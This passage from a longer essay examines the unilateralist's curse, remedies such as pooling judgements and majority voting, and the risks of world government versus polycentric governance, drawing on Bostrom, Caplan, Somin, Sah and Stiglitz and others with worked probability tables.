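Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is 0.159, so a single actor would make the mistake about one time in six. With four actors the probability is 49.9 per cent (Bostrom and his co-authors round this up and say that it passes 50), and with five it is 57.8 per cent. With twenty, as in the sulphate case, it is 96.8 per cent. The risk is much lower if the act is more obviously harmful:

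| Actors able to act alone | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |

The curse can matter for catastrophic harms as well as minor ones, because the units here are standard deviations of the error. An act that might kill a billion people belongs in the first column if estimates of its value typically miss by as much as the harm itself. Experts disagree most about new technologies with a small chance of disaster, so the largest risks may well be in that column.

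Assuming that errors are independent probably exaggerates the curse. Twenty governments that relied on the same climate model would share its mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, they would all make the same decision, and the risk would stay at 15.9 per cent however many governments there were.

Some real cases have the same form. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept the secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon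 to judge that decision. These cases show that the curse can occur without exotic technology, but a few anecdotes can't establish how often it does serious damage.

### When any one actor can say no

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when every actor has a veto. Suppose a treaty would be good for the world, with a true value of +1, and takes effect only if all its parties accept it. Each party has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The first column of the table then gives the probability that at least one party blocks it, which for twenty parties is again 96.8 per cent. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had only a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a good treaty, there would be only a 14 per cent chance that all of them accepted it.

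Bostrom and colleagues treat cases where any one member of a group can block an action as the same curse in reverse, and the UN Security Council is one of their examples. Many vetoes there reflect national interests, but some may come from honest disagreement about the common good. For instance, when the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

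This makes the curse an awkward argument for the kind of global governance states usually set up. If no country could spray sulphates until every other country agreed, the world would hardly ever act, instead of acting too readily. That rule might be right for a reckless experiment but terrible for a defence that humanity urgently needed. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once a set number of states have ratified them, but states that refuse to join are still free to act alone, so the original curse returns.

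### Which remedies need a central authority?

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good, or block others from acting, should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The first is to share information. If five governments pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of going ahead with an act worth −1 would fall from 57.8 to 1.3 per cent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. This requires trust and good communication but no central authority. However, people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the evidence at all. Scientists who had accidentally created an airborne form of HIV could not consult every other laboratory about whether to keep it secret without revealing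 it.

Another remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence before going ahead. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value (the "winner's curse"), so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a government that alone favours spraying sulphates should ask why the other nineteen disagree. If the possible values of the act also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, instead of 0. For four actors, the best threshold is about 1. With that threshold, four actors would carry out an act worth −1 only 8.8 per cent of the time, instead of 49.9 per cent. But they would miss an act worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, up from almost never. Actors can do this without communicating, though they need some idea of how many others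 could act.

The remaining approach is to defer to a group, an institution or a chosen individual, while staying free to disagree. Even an absurd rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to act decide, would reduce the number of deciders to one and the risk to 15.9 per cent. A majority vote among five independent actors does much better, wrongly favouring the act only 3.1 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore a much stronger reason to combine many judgements than to hand the decision to a single ruler, whose errors nobody else would correct.

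A vote needs an agreed procedure and losers who accept the result, but it doesn't need a government. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different sources. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on safety guidelines. Laws can also bind everyone to one decision, but national laws may only move the problem from individuals to countries. If each country decides for itself whether to permit something, the most enthusiastic country is the most likely to allow it.

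To lift the curse, then, an arrangement must cover everyone who can act. For sulphates, an agreement among the twenty capable governments would be enough, without a world government. Even a partial agreement would help. If eighteen of the twenty followed the majority and two still acted on their own estimates, the risk from those two would be 29 per cent, far below the original 96.8. By contrast, in Bostrom's case of a pathogen that could kill billions, a single state that refuses to cooperate could ruin the scheme.

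Who should get a vote is harder to settle. If only capable actors vote, two of three might favour something that almost all of the millions of people it affects oppose. A country that thought a technology too dangerous to develop would have no say over its use, which would tilt the vote towards enthusiasts. It also seems unfair to count the vote of a country that means to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open, but they note that limiting the vote to capable actors has a practical advantage, because those actors are often easy to identify.

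### Would sensible actors restrain themselves?

The high figures for the curse assume that everybody naively follows their own estimate. A blog post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, uses game theory to explain why rational altruists would not. Imagine fifteen scientists who must each decide, without consulting the others, whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each has a private impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. One scientist's decision matters only if none of the others publishes. In that case, if the others all followed their impressions, all fourteen must have thought publication harmful, so a scientist who thinks it beneficial should conclude that she is almost certainly wrong and not publish.

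But if everybody reasons like this, nobody publishes, whatever their own impression. The others' silence is then no longer evidence, and the optimist has reason to trust her own impression again. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. A group of rational scientists following this rule would publish a harmful discovery about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a naive group. They would also suppress a beneficial discovery about 18 per cent of the time. Adding more scientists would hardly change the rational group's error rates, so the risk of publishing a harmful discovery would no longer climb towards certainty. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

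The scientists would be even more cautious about a catastrophic risk. If they wanted to be 90 per cent sure that publication was safe, an impression that was right only 75 per cent of the time would not be enough, and none of them would publish.

Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if actors share values and sources of evidence but cannot communicate, no single actor can do better by departing from the best strategy they could all adopt. Once they have adopted it, they need nobody to enforce it. But states rarely share the same values, and Bostrom and his co-authors already doubted that people would reason so carefully.

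Experiments give some support to that doubt. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. In one of the games, which Baldava describes and simulates in *Unilateralist*, a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member has a private, unreliable clue about which box contains the prize. Lewis and colleagues found that people usually insisted too often, because they acted when their own evidence only slightly favoured box B and did not allow enough for what others might know. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

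Scenarios and games for small prizes are an imperfect guide to what a cabinet would do about the climate. Still, the result suggests that the curse may be weaker among a few nuclear-armed governments than among thousands of laboratories, where each scientist can assume that someone else will publish anyway. It also suggests that reducing the number of capable actors would help even if more than one remained.

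### What existing institutions already do

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often already manages the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Investors back ideas that most people consider worthless, and the economy benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet with sulphates against the wishes of the rest of the world. He expects long and tedious negotiations in which governments share their information and estimates, as they have over pollution.

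Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, has since tested part of that prediction. In 2022 it began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States, and it sells the launches as "cooling credits". According to LatestLY's 2026 report *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, it had released 213 balloons, too few to measurably benefit the climate. Mexico responded by banning such releases over its territory. Another start-up, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million. Contributors to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office, were still worried about the lack of binding international rules for research.

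So somebody did act alone, but on a harmless scale, and a national government then stopped it within its own borders. Doing it on a dangerous scale would take longer. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about 0.5 degrees for only a few years. A country that wanted lasting cooling would have to keep spraying, which would give other governments time to object. Sulphates are therefore a fairly mild example of the curse compared with a contagious virus or a published bomb design, which nobody could call back.

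Armstrong sees the greatest need for caution in three areas: very unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He mentions experiments that give influenza viruses new abilities, for which researchers relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary science. He says future artificial intelligence belongs in all three areas. Focusing on these areas narrows the argument considerably, but they include most of the risks that supporters and opponents of global governance disagree about.

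### The record of people who acted alone

History provides the most uncomfortable evidence against the principle of conformity. Its authors concede that it is not at all clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it, since mavericks began much of what people now recognise as progress. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admits more frankly that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. It calls this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation".

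They offer several explanations for the apparent success of people who acted alone. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Perhaps scholars in the past were far too deferential, and the curse pushed them back towards the right balance. Or humanity may have been lucky. If so, a long run of successes would be less impressive than it looks, because the inventors and dissidents were in effect making a single bet on science, which they won.

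These explanations lead to different advice. If the record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was correcting an excess of conformity, they should adopt it only where that excess no longer exists, as the authors think may be the case in modern science. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that the excess remains. He says dissenters still face tribal loyalty, lawsuits, lost funding and worse, so a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. His heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, he thinks the dangers are already widely understood, and he would rather hear arguments about specific harms.

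Hornbein is persuasive about most of life but less so about existential risk. The gains from a thousand successful mavericks could not make up for one who caused extinction, and the historical record cannot include such a case because nobody would survive to write it. Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, also fits the other side of the argument. He acted alone, but he did it by withholding approval from a step towards nuclear war, so his example is a reason to require several people's consent before anyone can do something catastrophic.

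Majority voting, the favourite remedy of Hornbein's opponents, is also limited because it corrects errors only to the extent that voters think independently. A reader of Hornbein's post pointed out that if 90 per cent of a population take their opinions from one guru, a majority vote counts the guru's opinion many times over. Pressure to conform could destroy voters' independence. Bostrom and his co-authors address this with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", but it may be difficult to build an institution that punishes people for acting on their own views without discouraging them from having any.

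The 2013 paper raises another worry, that better coordination can help a group at the public's expense. Mafia bosses who follow the principle would hold their cartel together, even though the public would be safer if each boss left as soon as it suited him. The same could be true of a group of powerful states.

### The opposite errors of hierarchies and dispersed deciders

Economists had already studied the trade-off between acting too readily and too rarely. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways to screen proposals. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge each proposal independently, and it goes ahead if either accepts it. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau passes the proposals it accepts to a higher one, which makes the final decision. If each screener accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the polyarchy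 accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is the formula for the curse with two actors, and the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*². The polyarchy therefore adopts more good proposals and more bad ones than the hierarchy.

To put numbers on this, suppose that each screener accepts 84 per cent of good proposals and 16 per cent of bad ones:

| | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted |
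| --- | --- | --- |
| Polyarchy (either may accept) | 97% | 29% |
| Hierarchy (both must accept) | 71% | 3% |

The polyarchy adopts an extra 27 per cent of the good proposals and an extra 27 per cent of the bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, the two systems do equally well. If a bad proposal does a hundred times as much harm, the hierarchy is far better. The polyarchy is better when the more harmful error is to reject a good proposal, such as a defence against an approaching asteroid, because a second decider can still adopt a proposal that the first rejects.

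Sah and Stiglitz then let the screeners choose their own standards. The firms are stricter than the bureaux, since each firm knows that nobody will check its decision and that the other may already have rejected the proposal. This is much like the higher threshold that Bostrom and his co-authors recommend. In a worked example with equal gains and losses, this strictness is enough to make the polyarchy more profitable when most proposals are bad, which is when the hierarchy does better under fixed standards. The example does not cover cases in which one mistake outweighs every success, so it offers little reassurance about extinction. But it counts against the assumption that dispersed deciders will stay careless when the dangers increase.

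Their model also treats an organisation's structure as separate from its rule for approving proposals. A decentralised system in which any unit can veto a proposal makes the same choices as a hierarchy in which every level must approve. A world government could therefore suffer from the curse if it let each of twenty regional offices license dangerous experiments, and independent states could avoid it by agreeing to require several approvals for each experiment. A later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), adds committees and works out how much agreement a committee should require. The best level depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the cost of extra evaluation, so a body that required near-unanimity to release an engineered virus might sensibly let any one member order a vaccine.

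## The case against a single global authority

Sah and Stiglitz model bureaux that make only honest mistakes. Opponents of a single global authority worry more that it might become dishonest, because nobody outside it could overrule it. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the fullest account of this fear in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He argues that a world government would remove the main pressure that has so far kept totalitarian rule short-lived.

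### Why totalitarian states have not lasted

A totalitarian government tries to remake its subjects' beliefs and habits through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Ordinary dictatorships, whose rulers mostly want to stay in power, have lasted much longer. Caplan asks whether the major totalitarian states ended quickly because all such states must or because they were unlucky.

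Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only military defeat ended it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had followed his generals' advice to pursue a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, but their successors loosened the state's control. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control.

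Caplan attributes these changes to new leaders who were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. He thinks the most important reason was the existence of freer countries. News of their wealth leaked in, and senior officials, who were most likely to travel, saw it for themselves and lost faith in their own system. Economic failure does not explain the changes well, because communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

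A totalitarian state can keep its future leaders from doubting the system by cutting itself off from other countries, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world state would escape it because its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

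A totalitarian world government would still have to find loyal successors, and Caplan expects technology to help it do so. He is less worried about surveillance of the public, since the later Soviet Union could already keep people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees secret sceptics inside the party as the real threat to such a regime. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose them before they reached the top, and longer lifespans might delay the succession indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could rely on AI supporters, whose permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure than people's.

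The history fits Caplan's theory, but there is very little of it, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Stalin's and Mao's successors may also have had a more selfish motive for moderation, since both leaders had turned on members of their own parties. Officials in a world state would have the same reason to want the terror to stop, even if they had never seen a freer country.

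### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they do not fit easily with the rest of his chapter. If unification brings a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny and the overall chance of such tyranny is 5 per cent, the chance of unification can be at most 20 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may mean a federation whose members would still count as independent countries. Otherwise, either the 5 per cent is too low or the 25 per cent is too high.

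A thousand years is also a very long time for a government to survive. If a regime's annual risk of collapse is 1 per cent, it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting that long; at 0.1 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance. Assuming the risk is constant, it would have to be about 0.14 per cent for a quarter of all possible world governments to last a thousand years as totalitarian regimes, even if every one turned totalitarian immediately. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century were far less stable than that. Caplan's 25 per cent therefore requires new technology and the absence of neighbours to make such regimes enormously more stable.

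The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower. Its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that most long-lived tyrannies would not be perpetual. A later version puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what 80,000 Hours calls a highly simplified calculation. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a tyranny that ended after a thousand years would count for Caplan but would not be perpetual. Caplan himself wrote in a 2008 post on the blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

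### No exit and a single point of failure

A world government could do a lot of harm without becoming totalitarian. In an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government even though he dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders. He wants people to be able to leave a bad government, which would be impossible if it ruled the whole world.

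Somin thinks that "voting with your feet" is in important ways better than voting at the ballot box. People who emigrate choose which government to live under, so they have good reason to study their options. Most voters have little reason to study policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Somin expects voters to be even more ignorant about a world government. Americans who know little about their own government's programmes would have to judge policies for Africa and China, and vice versa.

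The argument about exit is strongest against a government that taxes and polices people. Emigration offers much less protection against existential risks. Someone in Peru who objects to dangerous pathogen research in another country cannot vote there or move out of range of a pandemic. A world electorate might be badly informed, but it would at least include the people the research endangers. Somin accepts that a world government might make migration easier by opening borders, though he doubts that it would.

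Somin also argues that the risk of dictatorship builds up over time. If a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, the chance that it does so within a century is 63 per cent. (Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it survives as a democracy.) He thinks the annual risk could well be higher, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

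This calculation includes falls into dictatorship but not recoveries. If a dictatorship had a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a democracy again, the world would spend about a third of its time under dictators in the long run. That would be dreadful, but it would not be a lock-in, which is irreversible. Somin's argument therefore depends on Caplan's, which gives a reason recovery would be much harder without free countries elsewhere.

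Bostrom concedes many of these dangers. He warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A global institution would be further from the people it governed, and might seem less legitimate and drift from the public interest. It would also create a single point of failure. If an ideology or a special interest captured a world government, he writes, political progress could end, because the government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way.

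Even a well-meaning world authority could pose that last danger. It might, for example, ban a technology that later turned out to be the only defence against a pandemic. If it also banned every experiment that might reveal the mistake, the mistake could go uncorrected for a very long time.

### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Fear is one of the most likely reasons for states to unite. Communists and Nazis both claimed that the world faced a great evil that justified great sacrifices, and Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for world government. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a related worry in *Existential security*, drawing on critical security studies rather than economics. They are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed that policymakers treat humanity's survival as a security goal, much as they already treat the nation's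 survival.

Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies how politicians can justify exceptional measures that people would normally reject by describing something as a threat to survival. Hobson and Corry think this becomes more dangerous when the threat is only a risk. An approaching army is a direct threat, and the emergency can end when it retreats, but a risk is a possibility of future harm, so there may never be a point when the exceptional measures are no longer needed.

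Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. Any body that claimed to do so would be made up of people from particular countries, probably the most powerful ones. They fear that existential security would be controlled by a "global security elite", which could mistake its own interests for everyone's or deliberately pass them off as such. They point to the long record of violence committed in the name of humanity and civilisation.

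They do not estimate how likely such abuse is, and the possibility of it does not make an engineered pandemic any less dangerous. National governments also use talk of survival to gain power over their citizens, but they have foreign critics, and their opponents may find refuge abroad. A world authority would need some substitute for these checks, such as emergency powers that expire unless an independent body renews them.

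### Building the authority could cause the war

People who would like to live under a world government might still reasonably oppose an attempt to create one. Rousseau made this objection in 1756 to a plan for a European federation. He thought the plan was perfectly rational and that the federation would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he also thought Europe's rulers would never agree to it, so only a revolution could establish it. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages.

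The closest modern test came just after the Second World War. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* describes how American officials drew up a plan in early 1946 for the United Nations to take control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, then trust an agency staffed mainly by Westerners to take those bombs away. The Americans feared, especially after they learned of Soviet atomic spying, that they might hand over their weapons and then discover that the Soviets had secretly built some.

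Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the final version of the plan, made the terms harder. The United States would give up nothing until inspections were fully in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Stalin already had an atomic project and knew that the Americans knew about it, so accepting would have invited action against his own country. The plan failed. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be enough.

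Conditions for putting nuclear weapons under international control were in some ways unusually favourable in 1946. The most destructive war in history had just ended, and only one country had nuclear bombs, of which it had a handful. Today several rival states have nuclear arsenals, and a plan to disarm them would have to satisfy them all. Such a plan could also provoke a war, because a state that expected the new authority to leave it powerless would have its strongest reason to fight shortly before the authority was ready.

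Conquest would avoid the need for agreement. James Burnham, an American political theorist, thought a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. Craig considers a version in which the United States gains such a lead in missiles and missile defence that it can order Russia and China to submit. He thinks this would carry a tremendous risk of nuclear war and, if it succeeded, would produce an American world state.

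Caplan expects a more peaceful route to world government. The European Economic Community grew into the European Union without conquest, and he can imagine other trading blocs doing the same and eventually merging. That would greatly reduce the danger of war, but it could take centuries, so it offers little protection against a weapon that somebody might invent in the next twenty years. Somin adds that people might not notice a world government that grew slowly and never used the name, so they would have less chance to oppose it.

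### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Caplan accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The choice therefore depends on quantities, even if nobody can measure them well. Let *r* be the amount by which a central authority reduces the probability of extinction, and *t* the amount by which it increases the probability of permanent tyranny. Let *k* be how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction, so that *k* = 1 means equally bad. If extinction would cause a loss of *E*, the authority saves *r* × *E* on average and costs *t* × *k* × *E*. Leaving aside its other effects, it is worth having only if

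*r* > *k* × *t*

The next table gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would justify centralising, in percentage points over the same long period. All the inputs are illustrative. The top row roughly follows Caplan's estimates, on the generous assumption that unification causes the whole difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent. The middle row is a fifth of that, to match an overall risk estimate of 1 per cent instead of 5.

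| Added risk of permanent tyranny (*t*) | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 points | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 points | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 point | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the authority would reduce extinction risk by 4 points. If *t* is 25, creating it would be a mistake for every value of *k* in the table, and if *t* is 1, it would be worthwhile for all of them. In the middle row, it is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 0.8 times as bad as extinction.

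People who agree on all the facts can still reasonably disagree about *k*. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. If what matters most about extinction is the loss of a good future, such a tyranny is about as bad, and *k* is close to 1. If humanity recovers afterwards, Ord calls the episode a dark age, and *k* could be far lower. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put *k* above 1. That depends on whether most lives under it would be worse than never existing.

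The technologies that would make a tyranny last might also make it less brutal. Caplan notes that a government with docile, genetically engineered subjects would have little need for terror. These technologies would therefore raise *t*, but they might lower *k* for people who care mainly about suffering. *k* would hardly change for people who care mainly about what humanity could have become.

The estimate of *r* must include the risks of the transition. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attempt to build the authority starts a great nuclear war, and a 20 per cent chance that such a war leads to extinction. That adds 2 percentage points of extinction risk and reduces *r* from 4 to 2. In the middle row, the authority would then be worthwhile only if *k* were below 0.4.

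Tyranny could also make extinction more likely. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. He adds that such states can be very effective once their leaders take a problem seriously, as when Stalin rapidly developed the atomic bomb. A world tyranny might therefore respond well to an asteroid it could see coming, but overlook a leak from one of its own laboratories.

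A world government might even reduce the risk of tyranny, making *t* negative. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. A reader of Econlib (2005), where Caplan had previewed his chapter, argued that some kind of world order is inevitable, so it would be safer to plan a constitutional one than to wait for an empire. Caplan replied to Bostrom that any world government would have to begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become. He thought it very unlikely that one country could keep a technological breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others. If he is wrong, Bostrom's suggestion is much stronger.

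### Anarchy has dangers too

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accuses people who study catastrophic risks of a libertarian bias. He says they notice the terrible things governments do but pay less attention to the harm done when governments are too weak. He claims that even the worst excesses of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than life without a government affects the average Somali. He adds that the world had failed to stop the killing in Darfur or to spend $2 billion on sanitation that would save millions of children. He asks his audience to worry about these failures instead of "hypothetical totalitarianism".

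The comparison with Somalia is a poor guide to relations between states. Hobbes thought that life without any government would be miserable, but that the lack of a world government was much less bad, because each state still protects its own people's work and trade. Hughes is more convincing about enforcement. His examples include an international plan for reducing disaster risk that he thinks was exactly right but had little funding and no way to make countries carry it out. He also admits that between a quarter and a half of the world's people live under authoritarian rule, so a truly representative world body would give dictators a great deal of power. He wants those countries to become democratic, which is a good reason not to create a powerful world body until they have.

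Armstrong's *Singleton* tries to compare the two dangers. He thinks that more global coordination would help with most large existential risks, but that a stable world tyranny would itself be an existential risk. He would accept a world government if it were at least as good as any of today's developed democracies. From an informal look at history, he concludes that dictatorships are not very stable, and that governments are unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. Governments are most likely to get worse just after a violent transition, which is another reason to fear a world government created by conquest.

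Almost all of this evidence comes from countries that had neighbours, and Armstrong wonders whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere to go. He considers isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, but finds no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy. His optimism about dictatorships is therefore least reliable for a global one, which would have no neighbours. A reader of his post doubted that a world government would make humanity much safer, because wars between states might become civil wars.

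Armstrong gives useful advice about debates over constitutional design. Suppose a fully transparent world government would add 2 points of tyranny risk and a secretive one would add 3. If *k* is 1, both are worth having if they would reduce extinction risk by 4 points, and neither is if the reduction is only 1 point. Transparency changes the decision only when the reduction is between 2 and 3 points. It would still make a world government better, but people can easily mistake an argument for improving a world government for an argument for having one.

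### Can a strong authority stay limited?

A global authority can need broad powers even if its job is narrow. This weakens the most common reply to fears of tyranny, which is that the authority could be given only a narrow job. Bostrom's argument calls for no more than that. Inspectors who looked only for nuclear weapons could concentrate on uranium and plutonium. But Hughes points out that someone might make a biological weapon in a single small room, so inspectors looking for biological weapons might need access to almost any building. Caplan similarly argues that a world environmental agency could meet its goals only by controlling much of what national governments now decide about their economies.

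Constitutional limits may also weaken over time. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power, often during crises. An authority created to deal with existential risks would face one crisis after another. Still, those three countries are among the freest in the world, so their history is poor evidence that the growth of central power ends in tyranny.

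In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made a world of fully independent states too dangerous, but he rejects a world state modelled on today's nations. He proposes a "negarchy", an order in which institutions restrain one another instead of obeying a single superior. States would bind themselves through arms control and common laws. He argues that a government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without the armies and security services that make national governments dangerous to their own citizens.

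Craig thinks Deudney's proposal would fail. Before the world could be free of foreign enemies, somebody would have to disarm the nuclear powers, and afterwards somebody would have to make sure that nobody secretly rearmed. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so this would require substantial powers of search and force. Deudney also favours a liberal order led by the United States, which Craig expects Russia and China to reject. If they stayed outside, the new order would have to remain heavily armed against them, much as the United States is now. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could end the nuclear danger for good.

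Without nuclear weapons, an authority could in principle be both strong and limited. If five great powers had one unit of military force each and the authority had two, the authority could defeat any single state that broke the rules, but any three states together could defeat the authority. Nuclear weapons destroy this balance, because a state with a few dozen warheads can devastate its opponents even if it is heavily outnumbered. An authority that could disarm such a state by force without suffering terrible losses would probably be too strong for the remaining states to restrain.

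The authority's internal rules would then have to provide most of the restraint on it. Suppose five councils control its forces, and each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified use of force and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse. If all five must agree, abuses almost never happen, but the authority acts in only 59 per cent of the cases where it should. If three of the five are enough, it acts in 99 per cent of those cases and commits fewer than 1 per cent of proposed abuses. Majority voting works only if the councils judge independently, and a frightening attack could sway all five at once. The councils would also need armed forces that obeyed them when they refused to approve the use of force.

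It is easier to stop states from acquiring a new weapon than to take it away from them. A global authority can prevent acquisition with inspectors and modest forces, because no violator can yet threaten to destroy anyone, and its member states can together remain strong enough to resist the authority. To disarm a great power, the authority needs either that power's consent or enough force to overcome it. Outsiders would find it very hard to keep an authority with that much force within its limits.

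## The case for many overlapping authorities

If an authority strong enough to disarm a great power would be too strong to restrain, one alternative is to divide the work among many bodies. Supporters of this approach, called polycentric governance, see it as a way to avoid tyranny, but they also think many overlapping authorities often manage shared problems better than a single one would. Most of their evidence comes from governance on a much smaller scale than the whole world.

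### From city services to the climate

In the 1950s, many scholars thought American metropolitan areas were chaotic because each had so many separate governments, and they recommended replacing these with a single one. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren answered in 1961 that the existing arrangement might work well as a system. They called it "polycentric", meaning it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Such centres could still behave coherently if they competed, made contracts with one another and had some central way to settle disputes. Researchers would have to study a given city to find out whether its governments did so.

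Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), describes how she and her colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere in the 1970s. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed the smaller ones. But small size was not an advantage in every task, as metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments dealt directly with the public but only a few ran the crime laboratories and radio communications.

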